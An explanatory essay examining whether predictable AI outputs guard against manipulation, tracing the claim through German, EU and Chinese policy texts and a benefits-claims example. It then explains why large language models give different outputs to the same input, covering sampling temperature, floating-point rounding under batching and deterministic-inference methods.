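# Predictable and Consistent AI Outputs as a Safeguard Against Manipulation and Improper Use

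## Where does the claim that predictability prevents manipulation come from?

Governments, expert committees and research institutes call for predictability in artificial intelligence (AI), among other qualities. The word has several senses. The plainest is how well a given person, such as an engineer or an official, can anticipate a system's outputs, or its successes and failures. Some of these bodies argue that a system is harder to tamper with or misuse if its outputs are predictable and consistent with its inputs. The argument appears in few documents and takes up only a sentence or two in each.

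An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs. *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (AI4People, 2024) adopts this definition, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued in November 2023. The input might be a photograph, a question or a row of figures. In most current systems, a model turns the input into the output. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. During training, a program runs through past examples and adjusts these values until the model's outputs come close to the answers in the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, so even the builders may be unsure what the model will do with a case that was not among those examples.

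### A system that screens benefit claims

A benefits agency, for example, might use such a system to screen claims. The input is the claimant's form, with income, rent, household size and a scan of a recent payslip. The output is a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the claim is to contain an error or fraud. The agency trained the model on several years of past claims with known outcomes. Claims that score above 70 go to a caseworker, and the rest go straight to payment. Caseworkers record what they find, and every few months the agency adds their findings to the training data and retrains the model.

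People can abuse this system in at least five ways.

1. Someone alters the input. A forger changes the scan of a payslip so that the software reads a lower income than the employer paid.
2. Someone alters the model. An intruder, or a technician who takes bribes, swaps the model file for a copy that gives a low score to every claim with certain bank details.
3. Someone poisons the feedback. A corrupt caseworker records invented findings, and after the next round of training the model gives low scores to a fraudulent pattern.
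4. Applicants game the system. They learn which answers bring the score down and arrange their affairs or their wording to match, sometimes without telling a single lie.
5. The agency misuses it. The model works exactly as its builders intended, but managers lower the threshold for groups who seldom appeal, or pass the scores to another authority that has no right to them.

Manipulation here means deliberately influencing a system's outputs, through its inputs, training data, model or feedback, against its intended purpose. Everything on the list is manipulation except the agency's own misuse. Tampering is manipulation that makes an unauthorised change to the system itself, as the technician does with the model file. Improper use means using a working system for a purpose, or in a way, that its rules or the law forbid. All five cases are deliberate, but the model can also misjudge claims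 by accident, because it had too little training data or its code had a bug, and much of what policy writers say about predictability concerns such accidents.

### A question in Berlin

Where later authors give a source for the claim that predictability prevents manipulation, it is one sentence on page 38 of the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018). In it, the government "will assess how" to make AI systems transparent, predictable and verifiable, so as to prevent distortion, discrimination, manipulation and other forms of improper use, particularly where algorithms produce forecasts and decisions. The government assumes, without offering evidence, that these qualities would help, and leaves open how to achieve them. Further down the page, it states more firmly that, as a general rule, developers and users need to ensure transparency, predictability, non-discrimination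 and verifiability from development through to use.

The demand, at least in this form, came from outside the ministries. The key points paper of July 2018, a forerunner of the strategy published on the website of the economics ministry (BMWi), set out the aims of making systems verifiable and stopping unlawful discrimination. An online consultation followed, and in the strategy the government names the request for transparent, predictable and verifiable systems as one of the most important it received in that consultation.

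The word "predictable" may be a translator's choice. In the German text, printed as a paper of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, the three qualities are "Transparenz, Nachvollziehbarkeit und Überprüfbarkeit". The middle term describes a result that a person can follow or retrace, usually after the event, which is different from being able to foresee it. A claimant may be able to retrace a refusal from the criteria in the letter even though she could never have predicted it. A caseworker may know from experience that claims from one district always score above 70 without knowing why. Further down page 38, in a sentence on procedures for monitoring algorithmic decisions, the English version uses "retrace" for the same German noun. The OECD's *Politik- und Ordnungsrahmen*, a German-language account of Germany's AI policy, includes traceability and verifiability, but not predictability,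 among the standards it attributes to the strategy, though the OECD may have had another passage in mind.

The purpose clause also became stronger in English. The German aim is "einen effektiven Schutz [...] zu ermöglichen" (to make effective protection possible), while the English aim is to "effectively prevent" the harms. Under the German wording, retraceable systems give people the means to protect themselves or others, but people still have to use those means.

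This fits what the government then proposes. People who want to challenge unfair treatment should be able to examine the criteria, objectives and logic behind a decision and learn which personal data went into it. European data protection law gives them the right to have a human review a fully automated decision that uses such data. The government also considers setting up public or private auditors, to whom companies would disclose every element of a decision process except their commercial secrets. These measures address unfair decisions and an agency that misuses its scores. The German Federal Government has a separate goal for dealing with attackers on page 8 of the strategy, which calls for a high level of IT security to protect AI technology from manipulation and misuse and does not mention predictability there.

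### A testing instruction in Brussels, a list of virtues in Beijing

Another part of the claim comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), presented by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the Commission. The guidelines are voluntary, though later EU law introduced binding duties. They set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and predictability is not one of them. The nearest is technical robustness and safety, which calls for systems to be resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible. In its summary, the Commission explains this requirement by the need to minimise and prevent unintentional harm as well.

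The sentence that later authors took up is on page 22, in a passage about testing and validation. In it, the experts ask developers to ensure that the outcome of the system's planning process is consistent with the input. The word "planning" suits a robot better than a scoring program, but the instruction can easily be applied to both. If a form shows an income of 900 euros and three children, the score should follow from those facts, and a tester should catch a software fault that mixes in the next claimant's record. Such a check can catch ordinary failures but does little to detect fraud, because a score that follows faithfully from a forged payslip is still consistent with its input.

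The experts do mention predictable boundaries in the neighbouring sentence, where they ask developers to monitor the model's stability and robustness. This gives some support to a reader who connects consistency with predictability, but the passage offers no definition. A system could also meet the instruction and still be hard to predict, because an output can follow strictly from the input by a calculation that no person could do in advance.

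The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), whose lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, followed a month later, on 25 May. They mention predictability once, under "Be Ethical", as one of several things developers may improve to make a system trustworthy, along with fairness, transparency and explainability. For security, "Control Risks" calls for robustness, reliability and controllability. For misuse, "Use Wisely and Properly" calls for users who know enough to operate the system as designed. The *Principles* do not connect predictability to either security or misuse, although one could argue that users need a predictable system in order to operate it as designed.

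### A definition and a fact

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, brought these three texts together in a comparison of 36 documents that set out principles for AI. It treats predictability as a separate principle and finds it in four of the documents (11%). It interprets the European experts' sentence on planning and input as a definition, under which a system is predictable if the outcome is consistent with the input. It draws on the German text to explain the purpose of predictability, interpreting it to mean that transparent, predictable and verifiable systems "may" prevent distortion, discrimination, manipulation and improper use. It also describes predictability, in general terms, as a means of helping to ensure that outsiders have not compromised a system.

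Both readings are understandable in a survey that had to sort dozens of documents under common headings, but both changed the meaning. The European sentence was an instruction to testers about what to check. The German sentence described a task the government had set itself, but without the words "will assess how", it became a statement about what such systems can do.

The general description also rests on only four documents, of which Fjeld and colleagues name three: the German, the European and the Chinese text from Beijing. The fourth could be the "Joint Pledge" that a Chinese industry alliance drafted in 2019, though this is a guess. In New America's *Translation* of the pledge, predictability appears in Article 6, on transparent and explainable systems, and is not linked to security. Of these texts, only the German strategy mentions predictability and manipulation in the same sentence,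 and there the English word translates a German one that means something else. A count of documents could not have shown whether predictability prevents manipulation, because it measures how often authors ask for a quality, not whether that quality is effective.

An undated glossary entry by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab in the United States drops the hedge. The lab writes that predictability "serves as a safeguard against manipulation, discrimination, and improper use" by ensuring that outputs "remain consistent and free from external compromise". The entry cites the German strategy, the European guidelines and the Beijing principles, and recommends only the Berkman Klein review for further reading. It includes the three qualities from the German strategy as an illustration, but attributes the protection to predictability alone.

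The lab's explanation is close to circular because it includes freedom from external compromise in what predictability provides. If the technician in the benefits agency has swapped the model file, the agency needs to find out whether its outputs have been compromised, and the lab's explanation doesn't help it do so. A glossary has little room for argument, and the entry carries a notice that it is in initial development and open to comment. But the wording became more confident between Berlin and Rutgers, although nobody had added an experiment or a case in which predictability stopped an attack.

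### What would have to be true

The claim's origins are weak, but the idea behind it is sensible. People who know what a system ought to do can more easily notice when it does something else. A fair version would drop the word "prevents" and keep the German qualities together. It would say that where people can anticipate, retrace and check what a system does with a given input, those who manipulate it or use it improperly will succeed less often or be found out sooner. For the benefits agency, that version rests on seven premises, any of which could fail while the others hold.

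1. Somebody knows what to expect. For a given claim, a tester, a caseworker or an auditor can say beforehand, at least roughly, what score a properly working system would give.
2. The system is steady when nobody is interfering with it. If the same claim scores 40 in the morning and 75 in the afternoon, or if a harmless change of wording moves the score as far, a suspicious result will not stand out.
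3. This steadiness survives an opponent. A system that copes with typing errors must also cope with a forger who has tried a hundred versions of a payslip to find the one that works.
4. Tampering leaves a mark where people look. The technician's copy of the model has to give different scores on claims that somebody actually checks, and not only on those of his paying customers.
5. The behaviour that people expect is itself lawful, and those who see a departure from it, or an abuse of it, have the power to act. An agency can treat a group unfairly in a way that everyone foresees.
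6. What people know about the system helps its defenders more than it helps applicants who want to game it, although both may learn from the same published criteria.
7. All of this stays true after the agency retrains the model, or else the people who check the scores can renew their expectations in time and can tell a legitimate change from the work of the caseworker with the invented findings.

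## What does it mean for an AI system to be predictable?

A caseworker who calls the benefits agency's model predictable may mean that the same form always gets the same score, or that she knows which kinds of claim the model gets wrong. A system can have either property without the other. The word has no agreed meaning. When the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a study of military AI in the press release *Mystery Machines* (2020), it noted "significant ambiguity" about what the word means for an intelligent system.

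"Predictable" can refer to at least six properties of an AI system, which differ in who can predict what.

### Six properties of a claims model

A system is deterministic if an identical input, system state and configuration always give an identical output. Anyone who has a copy of the agency's model, its settings and a claimant's form can then run the copy to find the score, but a claimant who has only the form cannot. The definition has to include the system's state because some models, called recurrent models, carry information over from one input to the next. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that the output of these models depends on their internal state as well as on the input. The same form could score 40 after one claim and 55 after another without any randomness, and somebody who saw only the forms and the scores would think the difference was due to chance.

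Consistency is agreement between outputs that should agree, either on repeated runs or on inputs that mean the same thing or are logically related. For example, two forms might be identical except that one gives an income of 900 euros a month and the other 10,800 euros a year. A caseworker who has seen the first form's score should be able to predict the second. A deterministic model can still be inconsistent if it always scores the monthly version 40 and the yearly version 75. Testing for this kind of consistency also requires someone to decide which inputs count as equivalent, which testing for determinism does not.

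In technical standards, "consistency" can mean something else. *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2020), published by the two international bodies that jointly set standards for information technology, defines it as uniformity and freedom from contradiction among the documents or parts of a system. A firm could partly meet this definition by removing contradictions from its manuals. The report's definition of reliability, "consistent intended behaviour and results", is closer to what policy writers seem to want.

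Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions change, whether accidentally or deliberately. For small changes, one practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the ideal as "if I change the input slightly, you change the output slightly". The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 includes a stricter property, stability, which requires the output to stay the same under specified disturbances of the input.

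The difference between the two matters at the agency's threshold. If a slightly blurred scan moves a score from 69.8 to 70.2, the claim goes to a caseworker instead of being paid. ISO/IEC's 2020 overview describes robustness differently for different tasks: a scoring system should not give radically different scores to similar inputs, while a classifier should classify them consistently. People who know one claim's score can then anticipate the scores of similar claims, as long as someone has defined "similar". The definition can't rely only on how many characters differ, because deleting a single digit turns an income of 1,900 euros into 900, which ought to change the score.

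Predictability can also mean being able to foresee when a system will succeed or fail. A caseworker may not know what score a claim will get but still know whether to believe it, perhaps because she has learned that the model misjudges self-employed people whose income varies with the seasons. Without that knowledge, she faces what *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* calls the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which are wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability for the same reason. A model that fails on every self-employed claimant with seasonal income is unreliable for those claims, but its failures are predictable, so the agency can send the claims straight to a person.

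Bounds on a system's outputs let people rule out some outcomes without knowing anything about the model. They need only know the rule and trust that it is enforced, for example that the software limits every score to between 0 and 100, or will not stop a payment without a caseworker's signature. ISO/IEC's *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) includes among its control measures a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. Companies also narrow what a system does. One respondent in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a set of industry interviews, reported that the firm had cut some functions to make its system more predictable and had seen fewer unexplained results. This is the firm's own account, and it concerns ordinary faults rather than manipulation. Bounds also don't limit what a model does within them, so they would not stop the low scores from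 the bribed technician's copy, which fall between 0 and 100.

Constancy over time means that a system treats the same case today as it did last month. An auditor with last year's records can then anticipate this year's scores on the same claims without understanding how the model reached them. The agency's model can lose constancy whenever the agency retrains it, even if every version is deterministic. This is a serious problem for safety engineers. ISO/IEC warn in their 2024 report that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier testing, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined.

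Freezing the model solves that problem but leaves others. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* treats unpredictability as intrinsic to "frozen" systems too, although people usually associate it with systems that keep learning. A model that hasn't changed for years can still respond in a way nobody expected to a claim unlike any in its training data.

### Four hard cases

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. It is deterministic, it does not change over time, and its output always has the stated format. But changing one letter of the file gives a string that looks unrelated, and nobody can predict the string without computing it. This makes hashes good at exposing altered files, since an altered file's string will not match the one on record. A defender with a trusted record and the means to repeat the computation can detect a change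 without being able to predict any output.

A perfect copy of a fair die would not help anyone predict the next roll, but totals over many rolls are predictable. In 6,000 rolls, about 1,000 will be sixes, and a count below 940 or above 1,060 would occur less than one time in twenty. An inspector who counts 1,300 sixes has good reason to examine the die. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) uses dice to explain two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something knowable, such as how the system treated past cases, and more observation reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, so it remains however much one observes. If the agency's model had a random element, a caseworker could study it for years and still be unable to predict an individual score, but a statistician could notice that too many claims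 with the same bank details had passed.

Suppose the agency replaced its model with a line of code that rejects every claim. The code would be deterministic, consistent and constant. It would also be robust in the sense of stability, because no forged payslip could change its output. But it would be useless to the agency and would harm honest claimants. Everyone could predict that it would reject a given claim, but they could predict whether the rejection would be correct only if they already knew whether the claim was sound.

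By contrast, an amateur playing a strong chess engine can confidently predict that it will beat her, but not which moves it will make. If she could predict its moves, she would play as well as it does. Her confidence in the result would help little against sabotage, though. If someone altered the engine to play badly in one rare opening, she would still expect it to win and would usually be right.

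### What the published definitions measure

The standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), gives predictability its own clause, separate from robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability and transparency. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023), the standard describes predictability as a property that enables "reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the outcome". This is broad enough to cover almost all of the six properties, because an assumption might concern an exact score, a range or a long-run rate. The term "stakeholders" is just as broad, since ISO/IEC's 2020 overview counts anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it. That seems to include an applicant looking for answers that lower the score.

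The same overview suggests ways to measure predictability, several of which measure people's responses more than the machine itself. Researchers can ask participants to infer a robot's goals and predict its next action. They can time how long a user takes to work out the system's intention, assuming that a quick reaction indicates a predictable system. They can also record how often people look at the robot, assuming that they watch an unpredictable one more. The bodies also recommend testing the system under many combinations of conditions so that users know what to expect.

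*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, starts from the demand that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. It distinguishes technical predictability, which is whether a system performs as well in use as it did in testing or earlier use, from operational predictability, which is whether people can anticipate its individual actions. A chess engine has high technical predictability but low operational predictability. The distinction matters in practice to a commander because a weapon with an excellent test record may still take an action that nobody foresaw, in a place that nobody could describe beforehand.

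Zhou and colleagues offer the most exact definition, which concerns anticipating a system's validity rather than its output. Validity is a measurable result, such as whether an answer is correct or a journey is safe. They imagine six self-driving systems, each with an average validity of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another as the fog gets thicker, and two show no simple pattern. A passenger has good reason to prefer a car whose failures depend on how winding the road is, because she can look at a map and decide when to drive herself.

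In its simpler form, for a system without memory, their measure of unpredictability is:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

i is a case, s is the system and u is the user. V is the validity of the result, and v is the value it turns out to have. Before the result is seen, a forecaster p̂ assigns a probability to each possible value of V, and S is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from v. E averages the penalty over the cases that arise. F_b is the set of forecasters allowed by a budget b, which may limit their data, time or computing power. Q is the average penalty of the best forecaster in that set, so a lower Q means a more predictable system.

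Zhou and colleagues use the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is a 0.7 chance of heads on every toss. Under the Brier score, a common penalty that squares the distance between forecast and result, the average penalty is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. The same is true of forecasting whether a claims model is right, if it is right 70% of the time and its errors have no pattern. Suppose a second model is also right 70% of the time, but is wrong about every self-employed claimant and right about everyone else. A forecaster who could see the employment box on the form could then predict every error, reducing the penalty to zero. The two models are equally accurate, but the agency can know which scores to ignore only with the second.

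The budget matters because predictability depends on who is predicting. A caseworker with two minutes and an auditor with five years of records may get very different values of Q from the same model. In principle, a deterministic system has a Q of zero if the set of forecasters includes every computable function, but Zhou and colleagues note that finding the perfect forecaster would be intractable in practice. They also point out that a system that always gives the worst possible result has a Q of zero and so counts as perfectly predictable, which is why they want developers to pursue validity and predictability together.

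One practical product of this approach is the "validity envelope", the largest set of cases in which the system's results are good enough on average and can be forecast accurately enough. A system that is not robust can still be useful if people use it only for those cases. For example, the agency could let the model handle salaried claimants and refer everyone else to caseworkers.

This works for ordinary variation but is much less reassuring about deliberate attack, because Q is an average over the cases that arise, and an agency will normally estimate it from past claims. A forger looks for an atypical claim that falls inside the envelope on paper and still fools the model. A low Q on last year's claims is no evidence that he will fail.

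### Feeling able to predict

People can also be wrong about how well they predict. Schuff and colleagues tested this with 200 online workers and a simple program that labels a sentence as positive or negative by adding up scores for its words. Each participant saw 20 invented restaurant reviews with the program's labels, half of them wrong, then predicted the labels for new sentences, and finally rated statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner". For two groups of 25, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. Two of the example sentences appeared twice, so participants could notice when the program gave the same sentence different labels.

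More noise made people's predictions worse, but it did not make the program feel less predictable to them. Explanations of which words had mattered changed how predictable the program felt, but not how well people predicted it. The groups were small, and participants had seen only 20 examples, so caseworkers with years of experience might do better. The noise was also random rather than chosen by an adversary. Still, an agency that asks its staff whether they find the model predictable would learn only how they feel, so it ought to ask them to predict some scores as well.

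### Planning and resisting manipulation

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky want predictability for a different reason. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they argue that algorithms that take over social functions should be predictable to the people they govern, and they compare this with legal precedent. Courts tend to follow earlier rulings, even when a judge could now think of a better one, because people need to know how a court will treat a contract before they sign it. On this view, the law exists more to give citizens a stable setting in which to plan their lives than to produce the best result in each case. A claimant considering extra hours has the same interest in knowing how the agency will treat her next claim.

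Robustness against manipulation is a separate requirement in their essay, illustrated by a machine that scans luggage for weapons. The machine has to withstand people who search for its flaws, such as a shape that stops the software from recognising a pistol packed next to it. Being able to foresee the scanner's outputs would help a smuggler a great deal and an ordinary passenger very little. So the argument from planning is a good reason to make public decisions predictable, but it doesn't support the German sentence about preventing manipulation.

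Four practitioner respondents in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* discussed cyber threats as part of unpredictability, even though outsiders cause them. A definition that counts attacks as unpredictability is circular in the same way as the Rutgers glossary entry, although attacks do surprise their victims.

### Which property bears on which abuse

The matches in this table follow from the definitions alone. Whether they hold against a determined opponent is a question for experiments.

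| Property | Who can predict what | Abuse it could bear on | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Someone with a trusted copy can reproduce the exact score | Altered model: testers rerun old claims and compare the scores | A forged payslip gets the same wrong score every time |
| Consistency across equivalent inputs | Someone who has seen one score can state the score of an equivalent claim | Gaming through wording; unequal treatment of like cases by the agency | Equivalent claims can all get the same wrong score |
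| Robustness to small changes | Someone who knows one score can estimate those of similar claims | Altered input: slight changes to a scan gain the forger little | A forger can make a larger change, or one that nobody tested |
| Foreseeable success and failure | A caseworker or auditor can tell which claims the model is likely to misjudge | Altered input and gaming: people check the kinds of claim on which the model is weak | Applicants can learn the same weak spots |
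| Outputs within stated bounds | Anyone who knows the limits can exclude certain outcomes | Altered model and misuse by the agency: the limits cap the damage | Abuse within the limits goes through, and managers may be able to change the limits |
| Constancy over time | Someone with old records can anticipate today's scores on the same claims | Altered model and poisoned feedback: unexplained changes stand out | Legitimate retraining changes scores too, and an abuse present from the start stays constant |

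## Why can the same input produce different outputs?

Rerunning old claims can expose an altered model only if an unaltered model gives the same result twice. A large language model (LLM), which generates text, often doesn't. Suppose the benefits agency adds an LLM to check whether the letter a claimant encloses with their form explains their drop in income. The LLM could answer yes in the morning and no in the afternoon, even though neither the letter nor the model has changed.

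This has two main causes. Developers deliberately build randomness into the choice of words, and the computer's arithmetic adds rounding errors that nobody intended.

### From scores to words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the steps in *The Token Not Taken*. Software first takes the existing text, including the question, the letter and anything the model has already written, and splits it into tokens. The model uses these to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

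For a token i with score z_i, softmax gives the probability:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of coming next: "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so "yes" has a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, and "no" has 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. At a temperature of 2, they are 62% and 38%.

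To sample a token, the decoder draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.73 gives "yes" and a higher one gives "no", so the agency would get "no" for this letter about 27% of the time. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined by a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled run is therefore repeatable if the seed, model, text, settings and arithmetic stay the same.

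A seed can't control anything outside the decoder. If the agency's system also looked up the claimant's record, someone might have changed that record since the first run, or the database might not respond in time. Either way, the model would receive different text.

### Asking ten times

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how much sampling changes a model's answers. They asked a model each question from a multiple-choice general knowledge test ten times, and counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine answers were the same. This threshold is fairly strict. If a model's probabilities were split 73 to 27 between two answers, the question would pass only about 20% of the time, and with a split of 88 to 12, about 66% of the time.

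The table shows, for six of the models, the share of questions each one answered consistently. The first three have 7 or 8 billion adjustable values, and the others are several times larger.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
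| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

For the small models, overall accuracy hardly changed between repetitions. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 63.4% correct with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, yet it answered more than a third of the questions inconsistently. Gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. An agency that monitored only its overall error rate could miss that claimants with identical letters were getting different answers.

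Consistent answers were not always right. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was consistently wrong on 18% of all questions. The larger models may also be less consistent in practice than they were here, because Pinhanez and colleagues required only a single letter as the answer, while a long summary has hundreds of points where the output can diverge.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

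At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the decoder skips sampling and takes the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, would produce the same text every time if the scores never changed.

But computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so they may have to round after each addition, and the result can depend on the order in which they add. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can change the scores slightly.

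Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation in language models' outputs mainly to batching. Most of these models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions at once, and a common explanation for the variation is that the GPU combines the results in whatever order they finish. The lab's engineers reject this explanation for language models, pointing out that a GPU can repeat the same large multiplication a thousand times and get exactly the same bits.

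A server processes requests from many users together in a batch because this is faster, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may divide a sum among several cores and then add their partial results. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

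Such a server counts as deterministic if other users' requests are treated as part of its state, because exactly the same set of requests then produces the same outputs. But the agency sends only its own letter and doesn't know who else is using the server. A supplier could therefore truthfully call its system deterministic while the agency kept getting different answers to the same letter.

### One changed token

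Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with the temperature at zero. The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

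Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. But the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so a harmless difference can lead to a more serious one later. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens by running 350 requests one at a time through a small Llama model and then repeating them on a server handling six requests a second. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

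Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, examined how this affects test results. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, in each of three number formats: BF16, FP16 and FP32. BF16 and FP16 both store each number in 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and so rounds less.

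The largest effect was on a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024, its accuracy under BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The length of its answers to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Under FP32, both standard deviations were zero. The accuracy figure exaggerates the variation because the set has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point under BF16 and 0.12 under FP32. The configurations also included different hardware, so a customer using a single server might see less variation.

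Yuan and colleagues also show how the chosen token can change between runs of the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose it. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32. The extra precision makes such changes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

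In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues compared the probabilities directly rather than only checking whether the words changed. They ran four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, with batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 requests. Each batch contained one test question and a random selection of others. They compared the probabilities only up to the point where the texts first differed, so that every comparison started from the same text.

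Token probabilities varied noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. The pattern was similar for all four models. This suggests that some models look less steady mainly because they write longer answers or more often have several likely next tokens. It also means that rounding can change an answer above temperature zero, even with a fixed seed. If rounding moves the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.74, the answer changes when the decoder's random number falls between those two values, which happens about once in a hundred draws.

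These trials measure only ordinary variation, because nobody attacked the models. They still show that an agency can't treat every changed answer as a sign of interference.

### Adding in a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. For most operations, this means always dividing the work the same way, even when another way would be faster. The hardest operation to make batch-invariant is attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. Normal software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 one time and into a different number of groups the next. The batch-invariant version fixes the group size, for example at 256, which gives three groups of 256 and one of 232, so the sums are always split at the same places.

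With this software, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. Such a system would also let a customer check a provider's computation by repeating it. A different type of chip or a new version of the software may still change the result. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, now offers the method as an optional setting on certain recent NVIDIA chips. Its documentation page *Batch Invariance* recommends the setting for uses such as debugging and testing.

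The method is slower, though descriptions of the slowdown can be confusing. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) puts it at about 61.5% of throughput, the amount of work a server does in a given time. The original post doesn't contain that figure, but it gives running times for generating 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test: 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with a first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. The improved version takes 61.5% more time than the normal software, but throughput falls by only about 38%, because the server still does about 62% as much work per second. If throughput had fallen by 61.5%, the job would have taken about 68 seconds.

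LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) had earlier correctly described the same 61.5% as a slowdown. LMSYS adapted the method for SGLang, another program for running language models, and reported that jobs took 34.35% longer on average, or about 26% less throughput. The improvement over the original is hard to judge because LMSYS measured the slowdown on different jobs.

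Gond and colleagues found similar slowdowns when they tested SGLang, with throughput 24% to 36% lower in its deterministic mode. They object more strongly that the mode slows requests from every user, including those who don't need repeatable answers. The server produced 931 tokens a second when running 11 ordinary requests together, but only about 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because SGLang had to use the slower software for all of them.

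### Checking afterwards

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, uses the normal fast software first and corrects its output afterwards. It works in four steps.

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient, and holds them back from the user.
2. The same model then recomputes the stretch in a block of fixed size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary. The fixed size makes the order of addition the same every time.
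3. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If one differs, the server keeps everything before it, takes the recomputed token in its place and discards the rest.
4. The server replaces the intermediate results of the fast run with those from the check, so that small rounding differences don't carry over, and continues from there.

This is practical because a model can check many tokens at once much faster than it can write them one by one, and most of them match. Only requests that need a repeatable answer go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. Even when every request needed the check, LLM-42 redid less than 3% of tokens in seven of eight test jobs, and about 11% in the eighth, which used long scientific papers.

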